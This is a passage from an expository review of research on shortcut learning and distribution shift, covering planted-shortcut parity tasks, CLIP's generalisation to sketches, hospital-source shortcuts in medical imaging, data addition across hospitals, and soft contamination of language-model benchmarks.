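In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found tasks where balancing the groups was the worst choice, although the experiments so far suggest that a developer should weaken the shortcut, ideally until the groups are balanced. Their models received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to classify the sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. The researchers varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, and tested the models on 2,048 examples in which it never did.

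They trained small transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads, the components that select which numbers to combine. A run counted as a success if the model got every test example right at any of the regular checks during training. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded:

| Model | Shortcut right in 50% of training data | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
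| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

One-layer models trained on data with a strong shortcut relied on it throughout training. Two-layer models also learned the shortcut at first, but many later replaced it with the correct rule.

Chou and Hoang's explanation is shortcut saturation. Once the model gets the examples that follow the shortcut almost perfectly right, they barely affect its weights any further. It still gets the exceptions wrong, so they keep pushing it towards another rule. With a 90% shortcut, the average push from the exceptions was about 9 times as strong as that from the other examples in the one-layer, one-head model and 17 times as strong in the two-layer, two-head model.

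These figures compare equal numbers of examples, but in training the exceptions are outnumbered nine to one. A ratio of 9 therefore means that the two groups cancel out, which fits the trapped one-layer model. The exceptions outweigh the other examples only in the two-layer model, where the ratio is above 9, and that ratio varied widely between runs. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational and did not intervene on the mechanism.

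Another possible reading of the balanced runs is that the model fails because the odd-or-even rule is hard to find, as in the parity problem with 50 switches. When the shortcut is right half the time, the largest number carries no information about the label, so the model has no shortcut to learn. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the sum of the other four numbers is even in 90% of the training examples, which gives the model an easy partial rule to start from. The labels are correct in both cases. On this reading, the imbalance is a positive distribution shift, and a shortcut as such need not be an advantage.

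Variants of the task are consistent with either account. In one, the model had to find the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the shortcut was to use the remainder of the first number. With balanced data, this shortcut is right a third of the time, as expected by chance, and two-layer models with two heads never succeeded. They succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time, and in 93% when it was right 15% of the time. On an easier task with numbers from 0 to 10, the same kind of model succeeded in all ten runs even with balanced data.

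The benefit thus depends on a core rule that is hard to learn from balanced data, a model with enough capacity to learn it, and enough exceptions to the shortcut that training keeps penalizing reliance on it. The capacity condition is the least reliable. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, the best one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%. Success could also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs with a 90% shortcut succeeded at some point, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance.

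LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a task where the label depends on whether two input bits differ, and another bit is the shortcut. They prove that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks quickly enough as the number of input bits grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent. They also have preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns the correct rule too, but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

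These results are consistent with the success of balanced subsets on CelebA and Waterbirds, where models could learn the core feature from a few percent of the data. Chou and Hoang did not test subsampling or reweighting, and their models were tiny. Their result is a reason to check whether a model can learn the core rule from balanced data before discarding the rest of the data.

### How common are such shortcuts?

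Experiments with planted shortcuts can show that a cue causes a failure, but not how often real datasets contain such cues. The researchers choose the cue, set its strength, and know which examples contradict it. A developer working with hospital X-rays doesn't know in advance which cues are present, how strong they are, or which examples contradict them. The reversed test is also extreme, since few real changes turn a cue that is right 90% of the time into one that is always wrong.

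The way a correlation arises may matter too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) plants shortcuts in text and sorts them by origin. In some, the label determines the cue, and in others the correlation appears only because of how someone selected the training examples. The test reverses the correlation, as in the older experiments. This sorting makes the planted shortcuts more representative of the kinds that might occur, but the experimenter still decides how often they appear.

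Datasets with natural correlations, such as CelebA, avoid this problem, but they make it harder to tell what causes a model's errors. Blond men may differ from blond women in lighting, hairstyle or label accuracy, and any of these could cause a model's errors on blond men.

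## Experiments that add, remove or diversify training data

Researchers can also change which examples are in a dataset that people use, then train the model again. This is closer to ordinary practice than planting a coloured square in images, but adding or removing real images usually changes several things at once, such as the dataset's size, range of styles and balance of labels.

### Removing the images closest to the test

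CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, learns from captioned images to match pictures with text. It classifies a picture by choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP did far better than earlier models on test sets of drawings. Researchers called these sets out-of-distribution because they had designed them for models trained on ImageNet, whose roughly 1.3 million training images are nearly all photographs. But CLIP trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, which has plenty of drawings.

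Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied how much of CLIP's success came from training images that closely resembled the test images. They compared test images with those in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, using a measure of similarity in both content and style. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had near duplicates in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

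This correlation could arise without the duplicates helping, if typical sketches of common objects are both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed 50, 100 or 150 million of the 200 million training images and retrained the model. Accuracy on the sketches fell much faster when they removed the images closest to the test set than when they removed images at random. When they removed the least similar images first, they could remove half of the training data without lowering accuracy.

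Their main experiment removed far fewer images. For each test image, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer than that. They also added ImageNet's own training images to the data. The nearest training image was then exactly as far from each test image as it would be for a model trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's standard test photographs, on the sketches, and on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions:

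| Training data | Images removed | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the similar images, about 4% of the data, lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 percentage points, so those images helped. But a model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's advantage over such a model was about 36 points before the pruning and about 31 points after it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high train-test similarity can't be the main explanation for this advantage, and that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data lead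 it to learn features that generalize better.

They also pointed out a gap in the experiment. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data. The pruning also equalised only the distance to the nearest training image, so LAION could still contain many more images just beyond that distance than ImageNet did.

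### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers filled this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contains near copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly according to whether the image preserved fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the 200 million. The classifiers also showed that at least 11 million renditions had survived the earlier pruning.

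They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, with and without renditions, and tested them on several sets of photographs and renditions. The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 pictures that the researchers labelled from one set of paintings, 101 were natural images. On the cleaned sets, the average accuracies were:

| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
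|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. But a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in its training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

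The two results are compatible as measurements because the experiments removed different kinds of similarity, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the second "directly challenges" the first. The 2023 study removed individual training images that matched a test image in both content and style, and CLIP lost little accuracy. The 2024 study removed all training images in the test set's style, whatever they depicted, and CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy. Both results fit the idea that a model learns to interpret drawings from drawings of many things and applies that to objects it knows from photographs.

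The 2023 study attributed CLIP's success to the scale and diversity of its training data, after pruning that data to be about as similar to the test images as ImageNet is. But the pruned data still contained millions of renditions, while ImageNet contains very few, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of scale. Given the later experiment, the presence of renditions is the better explanation, though the experiment does not show that a model needs close copies of the test images.

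The drop may not be due to style alone. The natural-only dataset also left out the ambiguous images, many of which mix photographic and drawn elements, and the researchers did not control which objects appeared in each dataset. Still, 17.8% is well above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, so the model learned something about drawings from photographs alone.

Earlier work had found that models trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, which predicts the object in a photograph but not in a line drawing. Adding drawings to the training data would make texture a less reliable cue, so the model would rely more on shape. On this interpretation, the renditions improved the model's inductive bias, but a test on renditions is no longer out-of-distribution in style once the model has trained on them.

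### Sketches of some objects but not others

These results leave open whether a model can recognise a sketch of a dog if it was trained on photographs of dogs but sketches only of cats. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this directly with smaller CLIP models. All the models trained on photographs of every object. The researchers varied which sketches they added and whether they also added four other styles, such as paintings and clip art, then tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of objects.

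Some models trained on sketches of objects that were not in the test pictures but were among the answers they could choose. Others trained on sketches of objects that were not possible answers.

| Sketches in the training data | Photographs only | Photographs and four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Other objects, all possible answers | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Other objects, none a possible answer | 27.1% | 36.9% |
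| Tested objects included | – | 44.3% |

Adding the four other styles helped in every comparison, even though none of them was the test style. Adding sketches of other possible answers brought the training data closer to the test in style but slightly lowered accuracy. For clip art, the same kind of addition made almost no difference (27.4% without and 27.6% with).

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a limited set of objects, a model can learn that sketches always show those objects, and then misclassify sketches of anything else. Accuracy rose by about 8 points when the training sketches showed objects that were not possible answers, which fits this explanation. But this does not prove that the shortcut disappeared. A model that still associated sketches with the objects it had seen could not give any of those objects as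 an answer, so the shortcut would no longer lower its accuracy. The replacement sketches also came from a different dataset, which may have been more useful for other reasons.

The shortcut would resemble the partial-exposure condition in the earlier experiments on rules and exemplars, where the cue appeared in training with only some of the labels.

A more extreme failure occurred with quickdraw, a collection of rough line drawings. Models trained on drawings of some objects correctly classified 50.7% of new drawings of those objects, but only 1.7% of drawings of other objects. The models could therefore classify drawings in this style, but what they had learned about objects from photographs did not transfer. Quickdraw images also activated fewer of the same network components as other images of the same object.

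Kempf and colleagues argue that the 2023 pruning experiment probably resembled the most favourable of their settings that had no sketches of the tested objects. The pruned data still contained many styles, as well as sketches of many other things, and a model can combine these to some extent. They add that other factors could have contributed.

### Adding a second hospital

A developer whose model fails at another hospital naturally wants to add that hospital's images to the training data. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When More is Less* (2023), using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays each. They trained a network to recognise a condition, such as pneumonia, first on one collection and then on that collection combined with another. They tested both versions on the same set of images, which came from both hospitals.

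They divided the test set into four groups, the patients with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy on the worst group. With 12 ways to choose a first and second hospital and nine labels, there were 108 comparisons. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them, or 43%, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore comes from having more data.

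The problem can arise because the hospitals have different rates of disease. In the MIMIC dataset, 6.8% of the images are labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH dataset. Within either dataset, all the images have the same source, so the source can't help predict pneumonia. Merging the two creates a spurious correlation between source and pneumonia, because the odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high for an image from MIMIC as for one from NIH.

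A model can use this correlation only if it can tell the sources apart, which turned out to be easy. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the X-ray. The networks were right 73% of the time when choosing among four hospitals, and 99.6% of the time when choosing which of two pairs of hospitals an image came from. Even networks trained only to detect disease represented the hospital almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in their training data. Cropping could remove the visible metal token in the earlier pneumonia example, but it would not help here because a tiny patch from the middle of the image reveals the hospital.

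A network can encode the hospital without using it as a shortcut to predict disease. The shortcut gives the right answer for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the hospital with less, and the wrong answer for all other patients. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, adding the second hospital raised accuracy on the patients for whom the shortcut works and lowered it on the rest. This suggests that the networks used the shortcut, because getting better at recognising the disease itself should not lower accuracy on either group.

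The harm also depended on the medical condition. Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but rarely with pneumonia, though both vary in frequency between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to recognise, so the shortcut improves the model's predictions less. This agrees with the experiments on language models in which models were less likely to rely on a shortcut when the core feature was easy to extract.

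Adding a hospital with little disease can also reduce worst-group accuracy in a simpler way, by lowering the overall disease rate in the training data. A network trained on the combined data may then label more patients healthy at every hospital and miss more of the sick ones, even if its predictions don't depend on the hospital. Consistent with this, harm was greater within most conditions when the added hospital had less disease than the original one. The group comparison is also evidence of the shortcut, but it does not measure how much of the harm each mechanism caused.

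### When balancing helps

Compton and colleagues made the disease rate equal at both hospitals, so that the hospital no longer predicted the label. They did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease.

In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, balancing the data was better than simply combining it in 45, but better than training on the original hospital alone in only 33. In the 61 cases where adding the data had helped, balancing lowered the accuracy in 26, probably because it threw away useful data. Balancing helped most when the disease rates differed most. Balanced data from two hospitals was worse than data from one hospital in 27% of comparisons, and in 16% when the amount of data was held constant.

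This method also raises the overall rate of disease in the training data, which could itself help the model find sick patients, so its success doesn't by itself show that the hospital shortcut caused the harm. Balancing makes the hospital and the disease independent across the whole dataset, but in theory it might still fail, because the two can remain related among images that look alike, and a model's predictions depend on how an image looks.

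Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme mixture in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. They started with images from a Canadian breast cancer screening programme, where suspicious findings are rare. To give their model more positive examples, they added only biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases from two public collections, so every external image was positive.

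The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On the Canadian test, the AUC was 0.737 for the model trained on Canadian data alone and between 0.620 and 0.644 for the models with added cases. Performance got worse as they added more sources. They had processed all the images identically, yet a classifier could still identify almost perfectly which collection an image came from.

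A source shortcut would explain much of this, but probably not all of it. A further test included external positive cases alongside the Canadian images. A model that relied mainly on the source should have classified those cases very easily, yet none of the combined models beat the one trained only on Canadian data. The external cases also tended to be clear cancers, so training on them may have done little to help the model detect the subtle findings that matter in screening. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the results more generally to the mismatch between the collections, including their equipment and how they were assembled.

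### More data or closer data

These imaging studies compare a few sources at a time. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) looks at the developer's wider choice between keeping a small training set that matches the test data and enlarging it with data that matches less well.

Suppose n₁ of the n training examples come from a source at distance d₁ from the test distribution and the rest come from a source at distance d₂. If distances simply average, then

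distance of the combined data = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

If a hospital has 1,500 patients of its own and we ignore any difference between them and its future patients, d₁ is 0. Adding 1,500 patients from another hospital doubles the dataset and raises its average distance from the future patients to half of the other hospital's distance. Adding 4,500 quadruples the dataset and raises the average to three quarters of that distance. For the family of distances that the paper uses, the true distance can be lower than this average but not higher. In the bounds discussed earlier, a greater distance raises the upper limit on test error, but the error itself may still fall because there is more data.

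Shen and colleagues trained models to predict whether intensive care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients per hospital. Adding training data from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at one of the other hospitals and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

To choose between sources, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the patients of two hospitals, and used its average confidence as a measure of distance. This resembles Ben-David and colleagues' method for estimating a divergence. They then added either the three closest or the three most distant hospitals to the training data for hospital 199:

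| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients only | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |
| With a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |

The ranking, which comes from a simple linear model, supports the usual advice to prefer similar data. The closest hospitals also did best for a second test hospital, but with a neural network, even data from the three most distant hospitals helped slightly there. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between distance and performance was only −0.30, so distance accounted for about 9% of the variation in how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race or death rates did not significantly predict performance.

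Training data from the closest hospitals did not reliably help every group of patients. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Some of these groups were very small, so a few patients could account for much of the difference.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a newer study involving two of the same researchers, measured accuracy separately for each ethnic group, using the same 12 hospitals and a second database. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every addition reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing sources by their similarity to the test hospital did not work here, because the correlation between similarity and improvement was not significant at any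 test hospital for either of the two groups plotted. Adding the source with the most patients from a group, or the highest share of them, was also unreliable.

Adding more data from the test hospital usually helped, but adding data from at least one other hospital typically helped more. This could be an example of positive distribution shift in real data. It could also be luck, since each hospital had 11 alternatives and only 400 test patients, and the best of 11 noisy results tends to look better than it is.

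Tan and colleagues found a stronger relation with outcome rates. The model was less accurate for a group when the share of patients it predicted would die was further from the share who did. Part of that relation is arithmetic, because a model that predicts death for 12% of patients when 5% die must be wrong about at least 7% of patients. But the relation also suggests checking the labels as well as the inputs when choosing data. Two hospitals can treat similar patients and have different death rates, just as the X-ray collections had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers got the best results for patient groups by combining added data with calibration, which adjusts the model's predicted probabilities after training.

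### Making the training data more varied

Data from another hospital changes many features at once. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of variety by using generated images of simple objects, with every feature controlled. Each picture contained three to ten cubes, cylinders and spheres of different colours, sizes and materials. The model received each picture with a partial description and had to fill in the missing words.

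In the training pictures, some colours appeared on cubes but not on cylinders, and others on cylinders but not on cubes. Spheres came in every colour. The out-of-distribution test used the combinations of colour and shape missing from training. A model that had learned to recognise shape would do well on this test, while one that inferred shape from colour would get almost everything wrong.

With eight colours, the model identified 99.6% of shapes correctly on familiar combinations of colour and shape and 0.6% on new ones, compared with 33% for random guessing. More data of the same kind did not help. Accuracy on new combinations was 2.1% with an eighth of the training data and 0.6% with all of it. The extra examples came from the same distribution as the in-distribution test, so the shortcut worked on them too.

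The researchers then increased diversity, which they define as the number of values that a feature takes in the training data. They kept the number of training pictures at 75,000 and used more colours. The supplementary results of *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* give these accuracies for shape:

| Colours in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
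|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

Accuracy on new combinations rose by 89 percentage points, while accuracy on familiar ones fell by about 3. Even with a quarter of the pictures, the model trained on 216 colours scored 81.0% on new combinations.

del Río and colleagues expected this because it is harder to memorize which colours go with which shapes when there are more colours. They first considered whether the model was running out of capacity and had to fall back on a simpler rule. But smaller models trained on eight colours relied on the shortcut just as much, and larger models trained on 216 colours did slightly better on new combinations.

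Two other changes to the training data were burstiness, which limits each picture to a few of the available colours (here three), and latent intervention, which randomly shifts the colours of a whole picture without changing the shapes. Each raised accuracy on new combinations by about 15 points with 64 colours, but by almost nothing with eight, where the model hardly recognised shape independently of colour. With 125 or 216 colours, accuracy was already high, and the changes made a difference of a few points at most. Burstiness also made the model worse at naming colours, by up to 14 points on new combinations with 64 colours. So a change that weakens a shortcut can make the model worse at recognising the feature behind it, which matters if another task needs that feature.

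### Mutual information between features

The researchers also measured how strongly colour and shape were related in the training data, using mutual information, which is how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there are only cubes and cylinders, in equal numbers. If they have no colours in common, an object's colour determines its shape, and the mutual information is one bit. If half of the objects of each shape have colours that are equally common on both shapes, colour determines shape only for the other half, and the mutual information is half a bit. If every colour is equally common on both shapes, the mutual information is zero. The study used a normalized version that takes into account how much each feature varies.

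Del Río and colleagues varied the mutual information, while keeping the number of colours fixed, by changing how many colours the two shapes shared. The model did better on new combinations when the mutual information was lower (a correlation of −0.79). But at similar levels of mutual information, models trained on more colours still did better. This supports Dasgupta and colleagues' argument that the strength of a correlation does not determine how a model will generalize.

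Inside the networks, lower mutual information correlated with a more regular representation of shape. For instance, the difference between a red cube and a red cylinder pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between a green cube and a green cylinder. A model with such a representation can apply what it has learned about a shape to colours that shape never had in training. The researchers did not alter the representation to see whether generalization changed, so the evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

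In these experiments, the researchers knew that colour was the spurious feature and could generate as many colours as they wanted. For medical images, the nearest equivalent is to add hospitals, each with its own disease rate and equipment. The studies above mostly went from one source to two or a few. Even in the coloured-object experiment, going from eight to 27 colours barely helped, so failures with two hospitals do not rule out a benefit from a hundred.

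The benefit of adding a second data source is still uncertain. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (November 2026) trained networks to detect glaucoma using one or two datasets, then tested them on another, unseen dataset. The networks trained on two datasets had an average AUC of 0.695, which was 0.048 lower than with the better single dataset and 0.034 higher than with the worse one. On one of the unseen datasets, no training setup did better than chance. Combining sources may still help a developer who cannot tell in advance which is better, because it avoids the risk of training on only the worse one.

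## Studies of language models trained on material close to the test

Outsiders rarely know what text a language model was trained on, because developers train on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and seldom publish the data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that there are no public figures for most models on how much test material was in their training data, and that third parties cannot measure the overlap.

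Developers usually check for contamination by removing training text that shares a long run of characters or words with a test item. Even with full access to the data, this check misses soft contamination (reworded test items), so some developers now compare meanings as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check on 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items.

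### Searching for reworded test items

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates. These are training items from which a model could learn all it needs to solve a particular test item. A duplicate can reword the test problem, pose a more general problem, or supply the key idea.

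One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data contained a function that did this with different variable names and a different method.

The search covered all of Olmo's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to convert each training and test item into a vector, so that items with similar content had vectors pointing in similar directions. They then took the training items closest to each test item, usually 100 from each dataset, and used a second language model to judge which were duplicates. They needed this second step because only 60 to 85% of pairs were duplicates even when their similarity was above 0.8.

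They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The CodeForces figure is less certain. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of them would find a false duplicate for most problems, and the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% in a check against human labels. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The figure could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search left out 99% of the pretraining text.

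Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in data that the Olmo team had already filtered. The team has since fixed this.

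Duplicates do not by themselves make a score misleading. Python programmers routinely flatten lists, so any large collection of Python code is likely to contain examples of it. Spiesberger and colleagues had to train a model on the duplicates to find out what it would learn from them.

### Training on half of a benchmark

In one study, researchers split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. A model that had just memorized answers would improve only on the half whose duplicates it had seen. The researchers call gains that reach the unseen half but not the related benchmark "shallow generalization."

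The table includes MuSR, a set of mystery stories that require reasoning. The reworded duplicates are the most heavily altered versions of MuSR items and simple paraphrases of ZebraLogic items. "Similar text" means the closest non-duplicate items in Olmo's training data.

| Benchmark | Further training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
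| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Reworded duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| | Similar text | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Reworded duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar text | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
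| | Similar text | – | 22.9% | – |

Training Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of MuSR stories raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points on MuSR stories that had no duplicates in the new training data, so it must have learned something that the stories share. It did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. This is weak evidence that the gain was shallow, because the puzzles may have been too hard for the model. It scored 28% on them, and guessing gives about 24%.

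The duplicates also came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and better solutions led to larger gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

The MBPP result is closer to real learning. Exact copies helped mainly with the items they copied, while reworded duplicates seemed to help with both halves. They also raised accuracy by almost 12 points on HumanEval, another Python benchmark. The gain on the unseen half of MBPP is 7 points, with a standard error of over 3 points on each score, so it could be due to chance. On ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates did not help, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test set, so the results on its "unseen" half are hard to interpret.

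### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated a natural rate. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples to an MBPP item were duplicates of it, which comes to 4 in every 10,000 examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training after replacing 500 of those examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 stories was:

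| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Reworded duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

Reworded duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the model without duplicates got worse during training. Halfway through, the two versions did about equally well on the unseen stories.

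The duplication rate is realistic for each item, but duplicates of the 125 stories together made up 5% of the training data. The rate also comes from elementary programming tasks, which are far more common in training data than stories like MuSR's. The experiment therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark with many natural duplicates, but it is weaker evidence of what has happened to MuSR scores.

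### Which kind of similarity helps

Training on text that was similar to the test but not a duplicate barely changed scores on MuSR and MBPP, and it lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topic similarity does not explain the gains. On this reading, the training data has to require the same reasoning as the test.

The control is limited because the similar text was often not very close to the test problems. For MuSR, even the closest text had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. For ZebraLogic, most of the close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. On MBPP, training on the similar text gave 48.8% on the unseen half and training on the duplicates gave 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The control rules out a large gain from the nearest available text, but it does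 not show what closer text might do.

Similarity of topic did help when researchers used it to choose a model's pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to example questions from a set of benchmarks and kept the top 10%. The researchers then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of the selected text. They targeted either ten common benchmarks or 39 others, and compared the results with a standard quality filter:

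| Text selected for | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General quality | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Training on text selected for the ten benchmarks gave the best score on those ten and the worst on the rest. The effect was much stronger when the text was selected for a single benchmark. In smaller training runs, text similar to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, led to scores of 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects where random guessing would score 25%. Text similar to MMLU led to scores of 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

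More varied targets produced more general models. Scores on the ten benchmarks did not improve when the researchers increased the number of other benchmarks used as targets from one to five, but rose as they added more. The number of colours had a similar effect in the coloured-object experiment.

These gains do not directly contradict the control in the soft-contamination study, because training a model from scratch on selected text gives it far more opportunity to learn a subject than a short period of further training does. In earlier experiments with GPT-2 Large on summarization and question answering, text from the test's domain often helped as much as the test data itself. In the CLIP pruning experiments, removing a whole style caused a larger loss than removing near copies.

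Duplicates could still account for some of the gain from selection. When the researchers removed text that matched the test items word for word, the scores barely changed. But such filters miss nearly all reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found these by searching for text similar to a benchmark, so selecting training data by similarity could pick them up too.

### Training on the test task

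A developer can also prepare a model for a test without training on any of its questions, even reworded ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For example, some developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but developers do it to different degrees, which makes their models hard to compare.

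They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing used in pretraining, α is the gain from more computing, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to mention these practices in their reports, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older ones for the same amount of computing, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

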